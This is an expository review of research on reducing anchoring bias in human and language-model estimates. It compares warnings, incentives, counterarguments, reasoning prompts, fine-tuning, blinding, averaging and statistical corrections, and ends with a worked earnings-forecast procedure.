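Warnings do not seem to protect people from anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues describe experiments by Wilson and others in which people anchored just as much after learning that the number might distort their estimate, and in which direction. According to *Magic of Figures*, even comprehensive information about the effect usually doesn't help. Selective accessibility would explain this, because someone who has thought only of expensive cars still has only those examples to use after the warning.

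Lou and Sun tested whether telling GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore an anchor would reduce its effect, using 12 questions from a forecasting game. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on the coming Sunday. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and another player's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. They then added an instruction to ignore the prediction. GPT-4's answers after the two predictions differed by 12.7 degrees without the instruction and 13.9 degrees with it.

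The other questions gave similar results. The table shows the gap between the answers as a share of the gap between the predictions, averaged over the 12 questions and calculated from Lou and Sun's published figures. It also includes three prompts that ask for more reasoning.

| Added instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
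| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

With only 12 questions, the small differences mean little, but none of the instructions came close to removing the effect. Any movement toward a prediction the user has said to ignore is an error, so the "ignore" result is clearer evidence of failure than the original anchoring. The wording may have contributed, because the instruction to ignore the hint called its source an expert, while the original hint gave only a first name and the name of the game.

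Lou and Sun also describe Nguyen's 2024 study of five finance questions, in which an instruction to ignore the earlier conversation did not consistently reduce anchoring. Naming the anchoring effect also showed no benefit in the earlier results for gpt-oss-120b.

Warnings have worked better against other biases. In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (AAMAS 2026), Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues gave five models 937 yes-or-no questions and added a sentence that favoured the wrong answer, such as a remark that everyone else had chosen it. A reasoning model then wrote a warning about the bias in each prompt. Accuracy rose in all five models, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did better than they had without the misleading sentence.

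That last result suggests that the warnings did more than remove a bias. The added sentence always supported the wrong answer, so a model that learned to distrust it could choose the other one. A model that gets 70% of the questions right by itself would get all of them right by always rejecting the suggested answer, without using any knowledge of the subject. This shortcut doesn't work for numeric estimates, because learning that 2,500 is a poor guide to the number of fjords in Norway doesn't reveal the right number. The paper did not test anchoring, and its results provide little evidence about it.

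Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested shorter reminders that asked the model to be aware of a named bias. In one test, the models compared pairs of texts after reading, for example, that 80% of people preferred one of them. Without a reminder, GPT-3.5 switched its choice to match the stated majority on 52% of pairs. The reminder cut this to 26%. For GPT-4, the figure fell from 21% to 14%. But reminders about the order of the options made no clear difference, and anchoring was not among the six biases tested. The method therefore can't be assumed to work for anchoring.

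### Incentives for accuracy

Earlier evidence suggests that paying people for accuracy does little to reduce anchoring. A prize for the best estimate also made no difference in Wilson and others' work, although Lieder and colleagues' participants adjusted further when errors were penalized more heavily. An incentive can help only if extra effort improves the answer, and extra effort may not help someone who can recall only one-sided facts.

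Offering a model a reward in its prompt differs from paying a human participant, who can spend more time on the question to earn the money. The model receives nothing, and if it answers directly, it does the same amount of computation for each token whatever the prompt promises. The offer may still change the answer, as any added text may, because of associations the model learned in training. Vaccaro treats the offer as prompt wording, one of three versions of the system prompt that a researcher might happen to choose. Rewarding accurate answers during training, which changes the model itself, is a closer equivalent to payment.

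Schoenegger and colleagues compared 37 forecasting prompts with a plain control on 100 questions from ForecastBench, using GPT-4o, two Claude 3.5 models and Llama 3.1 405B. One prompt offered a tip, two said that the forecast mattered a great deal to the user, and one explained that a Brier score would measure accuracy. Brier scores were slightly worse with all four prompts (0.004 to 0.006 higher), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

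The offer of a tip also rewarded extreme forecasts rather than accurate ones. It promised $100 for a forecast of 0% or 100% and $2 less for every percentage point toward 50%. Even if the model assumed it would be paid only when the event went the way it predicted, the offer would encourage exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance would expect $28 from saying 70% and $70 from saying 100%. The forecasts did become more extreme, averaging 16.0 points from 50% compared with 13.4 for the control. Studies of incentives therefore need to check which forecasts the promised payment rewards.

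### Considering the opposite

If an anchor works by bringing one-sided facts to mind, thinking of opposing facts should weaken it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years of experience. An experimenter brought each one a dented ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether it was worth repairing. He mentioned that he thought it should sell for either about 2,800 or about 5,000 marks, depending on the participant, then asked for their own valuation. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500.

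Half of the mechanics first had to list arguments against the experimenter's figure, and they anchored less than the others. The result is impressive because the mechanics knew the trade and had the car in front of them. But the experimenter presented the figure as a customer's opinion, and a mechanic may not want to tell a customer that his car is worth much less than he thinks. Asking for objections gives the mechanic permission to disagree, so it may have reduced politeness as well as anchoring.

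An earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson, which the same paper describes, avoids this problem. People compared the chance that a Republican would win the next US presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number, then estimated the chance. Some first gave a reason why a Republican would win, some gave a reason why one would not, and others gave none. The digits significantly affected the estimates of people who gave no reason or a reason that fitted their anchor, but not the estimates of people whose reason went against it.

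This could mean that the reasons removed the anchor's influence, or that they pushed the estimate equally hard in the other direction. Suppose people would say 50% without an anchor, the anchor moves them by 10 points and a reason also moves them by 10:

| Anchor | Reason against the anchor worth 10 points | Reason against the anchor worth 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50 + 10 − 10 = 50% | 50 + 10 − 15 = 45% |
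| Low | 50 − 10 + 10 = 50% | 50 − 10 + 15 = 55% |

In the middle column, the anchoring effect disappears even though the anchor still has its full influence. In the last column, the counterarguments shift estimates too far, so people with a high anchor give lower estimates than people with a low one. A second study by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments add together, which fits this account. If the account is right, considering the opposite works best when the counterarguments are about as strong as the anchor, and it could make estimates worse when the anchor has little effect.

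In 2006, Kadous, Krische and Sedor studied counter-explanation, in which financial analysts explain why a forecast might fail. It is meant for forecasts that are too optimistic. If anchoring on the industry median has already pulled a forecast down, thinking of reasons for failure could lower it further. To correct anchoring in general, analysts would have to argue against the anchor, whether it is too high or too low.

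Nobody appears to have asked a model for reasons against a planted number and then measured how far its estimate moved. The closest tests are two prompts in Schoenegger and colleagues' study. One asked for a list of pros and cons, and the other asked the model to imagine that the event had happened, then that it had not, and explain each outcome. These prompts improved the Brier score by 0.009 and 0.008, respectively, but neither gain was significant in the main analysis. Neither prompt contained a planted anchor, so any gain could have come from better forecasting in general rather than from less anchoring.

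Huang and colleagues tried giving the models relevant facts instead of asking for arguments. The share of anchored questions rose from 34.7% to 50.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and stayed at 40.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. The facts may have contributed to the anchoring. For a question about plastic waste from British homes, the added fact was that the UK has about 27.8 million households, which helps in working out the answer but is also another number that could act as an anchor.

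A proper test would label a number as random, ask the model for reasons why the true value is lower or higher, and then ask for an estimate. Other runs would ask for the same reasons without any anchor. Comparing the estimates would show whether the reasons reduce the anchor's effect or just push estimates in the opposite direction.

### Longer reasoning

The theory of insufficient adjustment implies that more thought should reduce anchoring, but the human evidence is mixed. Time limits did not increase anchoring in Röseler and colleagues' studies. Mussweiler and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in a sad mood, which usually comes with more elaborate thinking, anchored more than people in a neutral mood. Thinking longer about whether the anchor could be right may produce more facts that fit it.

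For models, the simplest version is chain of thought, a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step in writing. Reflection prompts ask a model to review and correct its answer. Neither made much difference in Lou and Sun's experiment, as the earlier table shows. Huang and colleagues tested similar prompts on two small models, along with their own two-phase prompt. In the first phase, the model has up to 128 tokens to set out its own criteria for the answer and consider how it would judge the question without a reference value. In the second, it gives a new answer based on what it wrote.

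The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model was anchored:

| Added prompt | Llama: two-step | Llama: priming | Llama: all | Qwen: two-step | Qwen: priming | Qwen: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| "Think carefully" | 38.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Rethink the answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 48.0 |
| Two-phase prompt | 19.0 | 33.3 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 50.0 | 40.8 |

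A general request to think carefully did not help, and asking the models to rethink their answers raised the overall anchoring rate in both Llama and Qwen. The two-phase prompt reduced the overall rate by ten points in Llama but not at all in Qwen. In both models, however, it reduced anchoring on the two-step questions and increased it on the priming questions.

The wording could explain the difference. In a two-step question, the anchor is a possible answer, and the prompt tells the model to set it aside. In a priming question, the number might be the count of notifications on a phone, so there is no reference value to set aside. The priming score also measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so extra reasoning that makes a model's answers more variable will raise the score even if the irrelevant number has no more influence.

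The samples are small as well. Llama's anchored questions fell overall from 34 of 98 to 24 of 97, which could be due to chance. The fall on its two-step questions, from 23 of 60 to 11 of 58, is stronger evidence. In Qwen, the corresponding fall was from 26 to 20.

With the two-phase prompt, Llama's overall rate was almost the same as that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning may not explain both figures, because DeepSeek-R1 is also much larger and has more knowledge, and GPT-4o did nearly as well without being a reasoning model. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* made a fairer comparison, between two versions of the same model, one that reasons before answering and one that does not. It did this for four model families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and the reasoning version was not less biased in any of them. However, only five of the 30 questions concerned anchoring,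 and the models answered by choosing a point on a scale.

The study also tried to vary how much the models reasoned by setting limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but the models used far fewer. Claude averaged 620 tokens at the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 at every limit above zero. A few hundred extra tokens did not reliably reduce bias, but the results are weak evidence about the effect of several thousand. Reasoning models did anchor less in Takenami and colleagues' price negotiations, so the type of task may matter.

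Telling models to restate every number before answering looked more promising. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, average anchoring fell on all five questions when the prompt included this instruction. The p-value was 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Five questions are too few for a firm conclusion, since all five would move in the same direction by chance about one time in 16.

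Repeating an anchor might weaken it, even though Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor in its reasoning more often on questions where it was anchored. On a hard question, a model has little else to use, so it may be more likely both to mention the anchor and to follow it. That would produce the correlation even if mentioning the anchor had no harmful effect. The restating experiment is better evidence about cause because the researcher decided when the models had to repeat the numbers.

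### Training and experience

Experience does not reliably protect people from anchoring. Financial professionals anchored less than students in Kaustia and colleagues' experiments, but Mussweiler and colleagues report that a sentencing demand influenced experienced judges and law students to a similar degree. The estate agents in Northcraft and Neale's study, which Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer also describe, could inspect a house and see the prices of neighbouring houses. Their valuations still differed by more than $7,000, almost 10% of the house's value, depending on the listing price.

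Experience helps more in some jobs than in others, perhaps because some jobs give more feedback. A judge, for example, never learns what the correct sentence was. But analysts still make errors despite regular feedback, and courses that only explain the anchoring effect have the same problem as other warnings. A more promising course would have people practise arguing against anchors and then show them how far their estimates had moved.

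For models, the equivalent is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on conversations in which the model had answered without bias, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The share of anchored questions fell from 34.7% to 33.3% in Llama and from 40.0% to 37.0% in Qwen. All of the improvement came from the priming questions, and the two-step rates did not change.

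These totals probably understate the effect. Huang and colleagues retested the models only on questions they had not used for training, and counted the training questions at their original scores. The number of priming questions on which Qwen was anchored fell from 14 out of 40 to 11. If half of the 40 were training questions, the whole drop came from the other 20, which makes it 15 percentage points instead of 7.5. Even so, a drop of three questions is weak evidence, and the lack of change on the two-step questions is discouraging.

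The experiment used few examples and small models, so it doesn't show what a large developer could achieve. Training on many questions with known answers, some containing useful numbers and others useless ones, could in principle teach a model how much weight to give each kind. Training it only to be less influenced by numbers would be simpler, but could make it ignore good evidence. Measuring source selectivity on new questions would show whether the model had learned to tell useful numbers from useless ones or to discount all numbers.

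### Prompts against anchoring in forecasts

Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt against anchoring and another against round numbers. In the anchoring prompt, they told the models to focus only on the evidence provided and not to let initial values or assumptions influence their prediction. This raised the average Brier score by 0.001, which is practically no change. The round-number prompt raised it by 0.011, which is worse, though the difference was not significant after correction for the number of prompts tested. Rounding itself barely worsens the score, so if the harm is real, the prompt must have changed more than the last digit of the forecasts.

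Since the researchers planted no anchors, the anchoring prompt had little to correct. It also told the models to rely on the evidence provided, but they had only a question. This may be why their forecasts were on average only 11.9 points from 50%, closer than with any other prompt. A user who adds such an instruction to an ordinary forecasting question may get a forecast closer to 50% instead of a less biased one.

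The opposite advice did slightly better. One prompt asked the models to find out how often similar events had happened and start from that frequency, which is an informative anchor. It improved the Brier score by 0.011. Another asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, and improved the score by 0.014. Neither gain was significant in the main analysis, although both were in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models.

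More elaborate instructions sometimes made forecasts worse. A prompt that asked the models to start with a prior probability and update it with Bayes' rule worsened the score by 0.030, even though Bayes' rule is the right standard for how far a forecast should move. Another prompt, which asked for five candidate answers and a choice between them, worsened it by 0.033. These were the only two significant effects in the main analysis. In a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, no combination of prompts produced a significant improvement after correction.

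### Which methods carry over

All of these tests used models that are at least a year old, and some used models from 2023 or 2024. The best current models may need a different remedy. Random numbers have little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a warning about them would make little difference. False figures from a supposedly reliable source did mislead both models, so a request for counterarguments would be most worth testing on those.

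| Method | Result in people | Result in models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or instruction to ignore the anchor | Little or no effect | No clear reduction in GPT-4 or GPT-4o | Fails in both; untested on current models |
| Incentives | Little or no effect in most studies | Promises in prompts did not improve forecasts; effect on anchoring unknown | A promise in a prompt is not a real equivalent |
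| Considering the opposite | Reduces anchoring, but may overcorrect | No direct test | The most promising method to test next |
| Chain of thought and reflection | Mixed evidence on longer thinking | No consistent reduction | Fails as a general remedy |
| Two-phase prompt | No direct equivalent tested | Helped two small models on two-step questions, but not on priming | Partial success; untested on current models |
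| Restating the numbers | No direct equivalent tested | Less anchoring on all five questions | Promising but unconfirmed |
| Training | Experience helps in some fields | Slight improvement in two small models | Unsettled; untested at scale |

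## Debiasing by changing the inputs or correcting the output

Removing an irrelevant number is more dependable than asking a forecaster to ignore it, because a forecaster can't anchor on an unseen number. Removal is also much easier with a language model than with a person. If the number has to stay, one can add an opposing number, average several estimates, ask related questions together or correct the answer afterwards. Each of these methods removes only some kinds of error.

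### Hiding the number

People find it hard to set aside what they already know. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research in which people who had learned a fact could not work out what they would have thought without it, even when they were instructed or rewarded to do so. Anyone who wants an unanchored estimate from a person therefore has to keep the number from them from the start. A user who has already shown a model the number can still get an unanchored estimate from the same model by asking again in a new conversation without the number.

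Christian and Mazor's experiment shows how much this differs from telling a model to ignore something. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions stated the person's race and gender, and a blinded version left both out. The table shows the average distance, in log-odds, between the answers and the blinded ones. A distance of 1.34 means the odds of a "yes" changed by a factor of about 3.8.

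| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted version, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blinded answers, although some instructions reduced the average advantage of particular groups. Adding a redacted version of the case did not help while the original was still in the conversation. The models came closer to their blinded answers only when they received the reply of a fresh copy of the model that had seen only the redacted case.

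The models could also call such a copy themselves, but they rarely did. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called one in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. They also did not always accept its answer. In a second experiment, about disputes between the user and another person, GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it did not. It is safer for software to start the new conversation and use the copy's answer directly.

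Christian and Mazor did not test numeric anchors, but part of their result must still apply. If software deletes the anchor, two prompts that differ only in whether they contain 900 or 400 become identical, so any remaining difference between the answers is chance. However, the deletion may be incomplete. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of the cases it passed to its copy, and Qwen did so in 78%. The remaining text can also reveal a deleted number. If a prompt describes this year's profit target of $2.20 a share as a 10% increase, a model can work out last year's $2.00 even after that figure is deleted.

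Blinding a model to a number also removes good evidence if the number was informative. In the *AIA Forecaster* results, hiding the market price from a system with web search worsened its Brier score from 0.075 to 0.085. Showing the model an informative number later makes more sense than withholding it entirely.

### Estimating before seeing the number

The best evidence for withholding an informative number until forecasters have made a first estimate comes from finance. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) reports an experiment on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. Users could normally see past earnings, the current consensus and each other's forecasts. For randomly chosen stocks and users, the site hid this information until the user had made a forecast, then showed it and allowed a revision.

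The blind forecasts were individually less accurate than forecasts by users who could see everything, but the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the blind average was more accurate than the revised average for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015, and its consensus became more accurate over the following year.

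Forecasts that are individually worse can have a better average. For example, suppose 25 people each have a private estimate with a typical error of 10, and their errors are independent. They also see an early consensus with a typical error of 6, and each person moves halfway toward it.

| | Typical error of one forecast | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 10 | 2.0 |
| After seeing the consensus | 5.8 | 3.2 |

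Each person gains by using the consensus, but all 25 forecasts now contain half of the same error, which averaging can't remove.

Da and Huang found that Estimize users gave the consensus they saw less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes, and their private information more. Blinding can therefore improve a group's forecast even when no member anchors too much. But seeing the consensus improved individual forecasts, so the experiment suggests showing it to a single forecaster whose estimate will not be part of an average.

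Software can collect a model's estimate without showing it the informative number, then combine the two by a fixed rule. This may work better than asking the model to revise its estimate after seeing the number. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, simple averages of the human and machine forecasts were more accurate than the models' own revisions.

### Showing opposing anchors

Lou and Sun tried to cancel one anchor with another by showing GPT-4 both players' predictions, instead of one, on the 12 forecasting-game questions described earlier. They took the idea from a *Psychology Today* article that advises people to gather information from many angles. The table gives GPT-4's average answers to four of the questions. The single-prediction answers come from runs that also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

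| Question | No prediction | After one | After the other | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Ottawa (°F) | 68.0 | 60.9 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Question 12 | 3,078 | 2,695 | 3,738 | 3,078 |
| Question 11 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Question 6 | 234,700 | 381,525 | 522,600 | 453,543 |

On eight questions, including the first two in the table, the predictions lay on either side of the answer GPT-4 gave without them. Showing it both predictions brought its answer back close to the original. On the other four, both predictions moved the answer in the same direction, and it stayed far from the original when GPT-4 saw both. On all four, the answer GPT-4 gave after seeing both predictions was within 5% of the midpoint between the answers it gave after seeing each one alone.

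The second anchor therefore does not seem to weaken the first. GPT-4's estimates fell roughly midway between the two, which is accurate only if the anchors are balanced around the right answer. Choosing such anchors requires already having a good idea of that answer. The technique of considering the opposite has the same weakness in people, since arguments against an anchor cancel its effect only when they are equally strong.

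Lou and Sun also compared the answers with GPT-4's own answers without the predictions, rather than with the actual outcomes. The Ottawa prompt still contained the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and GPT-4 answered 68. Returning to 68 could mean that GPT-4 was no longer influenced by the other two anchors, or that it was anchored on the previous Sunday's temperature instead.

### Averaging several estimates

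Averaging removes errors that differ from one estimate to the next and leaves the errors they share. Suppose the right answer is 100, an anchor pulls every answer up by 20, and random variation adds a typical error of 30 in either direction. The typical error of the average of N answers is

√(20² + 30² ÷ N)

This is 36 for one answer, 22 for nine and just over 20 for 900. More answers bring the average closer to 120 rather than to 100.

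Psychologists call averaging one person's repeated estimates the crowd within. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) summarises evidence that this helps less than averaging different people's estimates. The benefit is larger when the person reconsiders the question from a different premise, which may be because a new premise changes some of the errors that the two estimates would otherwise share.

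Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the same limit in 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated roughly. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been right on average for each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. In a typical model, about 91% of the variance in errors came from error shared by all its answers to a question. The prompts contained no planted anchors, but averaging would not remove the pull of a shared anchor either, because that pull would also be common to all the answers.

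Letting the copies discuss their answers did not help either. After three rounds of debate, the spread of answers within a group had fallen by 93%, but the shared error had hardly changed. Agreement between several copies of a model is therefore poor evidence that they have overcome an anchor.

Different models share many errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different models. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is

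N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (3 ÷ 2.54). In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, mixing five similarly accurate models cut the error by 6.6% compared with groups that used only one model, but no mixture beat the group that used only the most accurate model. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a forecasting tournament on business ventures in which aggregating repeated runs slightly improved the predictions of three models but made those of Llama-3.1-8B clearly worse.

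Averaging is more useful when each run finds its own anchor. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system whose runs search the web separately, and lists overreliance on a wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events) as one reason single runs are unstable. If one run starts from a base rate of 5% and another from 30%, their errors partly cancel. A number in the user's prompt affects every run, so averaging does not remove its effect.

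Jhang tested a format that takes less compute, asking for five weighted estimates in one reply and taking their weighted mean. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol had to judge how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher was both a lorry driver and a member of a birdwatching club. Asked directly, it answered 2%. Asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%, which have a weighted mean of 1.925%. The estimates were spread around the direct answer, so averaging them barely changed it.

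The format's effect on anchoring differed between models. For numbers from a random generator, it lowered Qwen3-8B's average index from 0.946 to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.039 to 0.197. Neither change is firm evidence, because both models' estimates were very noisy and Jhang did not formally test the differences. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the only model in the formal comparison, showed no detectable change.

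The format also differs from the crowd within, where a person can give a second estimate weeks later, after forgetting the first. A model writes all five estimates in a single reply, with the anchor and its earlier estimates still in its context. Extra estimates can also increase error. In a later preregistered experiment on probability problems, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Weighting the estimates in the average, instead of counting them equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

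### Asking related questions together

In the Dutch-book study, Andrews and Sarkar reduced gpt-oss-120b's incoherence by changing how they grouped the questions. Asking about all 14 stock-return events in one prompt cut the guaranteed profit from 0.0021 to about what rounding alone would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped. Pairing events with a weaker logical link made the answers less coherent, so grouping alone does not explain the benefit. Averaging five separate runs helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five.

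People also break the laws of probability, such as the rule that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. Jhang cites work by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 58.5% of people's judgements and 18.8% of GPT-5's broke this rule. In Jhang's own experiment, judging all the related statements in one prompt rather than separately lowered the combined event's probability, relative to one of its parts, by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points in four model configurations. This could be because the logical relationship is visible in the prompt, or because a single reply varies less than several separate ones.

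Coherence can limit the damage an anchor does, but it doesn't remove it. Suppose a stock's return must fall in one of four ranges, and a stray 70% pulls each probability a fifth of the way toward itself:

| Range | Probability without anchor | After the pull | Rescaled to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall | 10% | 22% | 16% |
| Small fall | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Small rise | 40% | 46% | 34% |
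| Large rise | 10% | 22% | 16% |

The four probabilities pulled toward the anchor add up to 136%, an error a model could detect if it gave all four at once. Rescaling them to add up to 100% halves the error for the large moves, though their probabilities are still too high. The probabilities for the small moves go from 6 points too high to 6 points too low. Nobody appears to have tested asking for all the probabilities at once with a planted anchor, on people or on models.

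### Reversing the pull with past errors

If forecasters always lean toward the same kind of number by the same amount, one can measure the lean and undo it. In the earlier example based on Campbell and Sharpe's regression, the past average h was 100, the forecast F was 130 and the slope was one third. The correction is

corrected forecast = F + slope × (F − h) = 130 + ⅓ × 30 = 140

This recovers the best estimate of 140 exactly, because the example assumes the slope is known and never changes. If the forecasters have stopped anchoring and 130 is now their best estimate, the same formula adds an error of 10.

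In practice, a correction has to use a slope estimated from past data, and such corrections, like Hess and Orbe's, often fail to help. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, found a similar pattern in two long-running surveys of professional forecasters. They estimated each bias from at least 40 quarters of data, used that estimate to correct the next forecast, and updated the estimate before each later correction.

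One of their corrections uses forecasters' latest revision, the change from the previous forecast for the same date. This correction has the same form as the formula above, with the previous consensus forecast as h. Another adds a constant, in case forecasts are always too high or too low. The table shows how each correction changed the total squared error of forecasts three quarters ahead.

| Forecast | Correction based on revisions | Constant correction |
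|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate (overnight interest rate) | 20.3% lower | 6.1% lower |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.1% higher | 29.5% lower |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.5% lower | 7.3% higher |
| Real GDP | 11.9% higher | 4.0% higher |
| Unemployment rate | 25.1% higher | 2.9% higher |

The GDP forecasts show how a correction can backfire. When the pandemic began in 2020, forecasters cut their forecasts. The correction treated these cuts as too small and enlarged them, but the economy recovered faster than even the uncorrected forecasts implied. Interest rates were the main exception because forecasters underestimated their decline for decades. A constant correction would stop working if that decline ended.

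More flexible methods may do better. Eva and Winkler cite work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a machine-learning algorithm improved professional forecasts of GDP and inflation for periods outside its training data. All of this evidence concerns economists, so it is uncertain how far it applies to analysts' earnings forecasts. A correction for earnings forecasts could use a company's distance from its industry median, which Cen and colleagues found to predict the errors. The correction would matter mostly for small companies, where the effect was much larger.

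Statistical corrections can also remove some biases from models' answers. Every model in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. A linear correction based on questions with known answers removed the models' overall bias, but not the errors specific to each question. The *AIA Forecaster* system corrects hedging toward 50% by moving its probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. One simple way is to square the odds, which turns 60% into about 69%.

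A correction for hedging moves forecasts away from 50%, which can add to the error from anchoring. Suppose the best forecast is 60% and an anchor of 70% has pulled it to 65%. Squaring the odds to correct for hedging raises the forecast to about 78%, when it should be lowered to 60%.

### What a correction for models would need

Correcting a model's estimates for anchoring would require a stable bias, which may be hard to find because models anchor more on questions they are less certain about. Suppose the right answer to two questions is 100, and the model is certain only about the first. An anchor of 200 has no effect on the first answer but pulls the second 40% of the way toward 200, so the model answers 100 and 140. A correction that assumes the average pull of 20% changes these to 75 and 125. The average error rises from 20 to 25, because the correction adds 25 to the first error and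 removes only 15 from the second. A separate correction for each level of certainty might avoid this.

It would also need a record of resolved forecasts. If the anchor explains 11% of the variation in the errors, as it did on average for the economic series, about 70 forecasts with independent errors are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the slope. The estimated slope would still typically be wrong by about a third. For a monthly statistic, 70 forecasts take almost six years. A model can forecast hundreds of events in a week, so a record could build up much faster if the bias is similar across subjects.

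The model version has to stay the same throughout, since an update can change the bias without warning. Users of commercial models can't always check this. Jhang recorded which models the study requested but could not verify whether a provider had changed a model without renaming it. Running a model with public weights on one's own computers avoids this problem.

One advantage of models over people is that a tester can measure the effect of an irrelevant number by inserting high and low values at random and comparing the answers, without waiting for outcomes. But if the tester knows the number is irrelevant, deleting it is simpler than correcting for it. If the number is informative, the tester still needs outcomes to judge how much weight it deserved.

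### A worked procedure

Suppose an analyst wants a model to forecast a company's earnings per share. The file contains the company's accounts, the consensus forecast of $2.40 and an expenses note about a $3.50 coffee. Nobody appears to have tested the following procedure as a whole, but evidence supports some of its steps.

1. Sort the numbers. For each one, ask whether a different value would be a good reason to change the forecast. This is true of the accounts and the consensus but not of the coffee. If it is unclear, keep the number. This sorting step is untested, although GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did respond very differently to random and recommended numbers when the prompt labelled them.

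2. Delete the coffee and set the consensus aside. Software should do this, check the remaining text for traces of either number and open a new conversation. Christian and Mazor tested this kind of blinding on race, gender and the user's side in a dispute, but not on numeric anchors. The Estimize experiment supports withholding a consensus from people whose forecasts will be averaged.

3. Ask for the forecast ten times, using only the accounts, and take the median. Suppose it is $2.60. Tests show that repetition usually brings only a small gain. If the analyst wants probabilities for several ranges of earnings, the model should give them all in one reply, which improved coherence in the one model that Andrews and Sarkar tested this way.

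4. Combine the result with the consensus. Suppose past forecasts had typical errors of $0.30 for the model and $0.15 for the consensus. If the errors are independent, the consensus deserves a weight of 0.8, and the combined forecast is 2.60 + 0.8 × (2.40 − 2.60) = $2.44. But the model and the analysts rely on the same accounts, so their errors probably overlap. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the consensus should get all the weight and the model's forecast adds nothing. Past outcomes can settle this. The *AIA Forecaster* results support combining forecasts in this way for prediction markets, but not specifically for earnings.

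5. Correct any remaining bias only if the correction has already improved later forecasts by the same model version. Such corrections have a poor record with economists' forecasts, apart from interest rates, and are untested for anchoring in models.

6. Repeat the whole procedure with the coffee at $1.50 and at $5.50. The forecast should change only by chance. Then raise the consensus by 10 cents. With a weight of 0.8, the forecast should rise by 8 cents, and any other result means that the consensus has leaked into step 3 or that the software has combined the numbers wrongly. This is the ordinary test for anchoring, applied to the procedure instead of the model.
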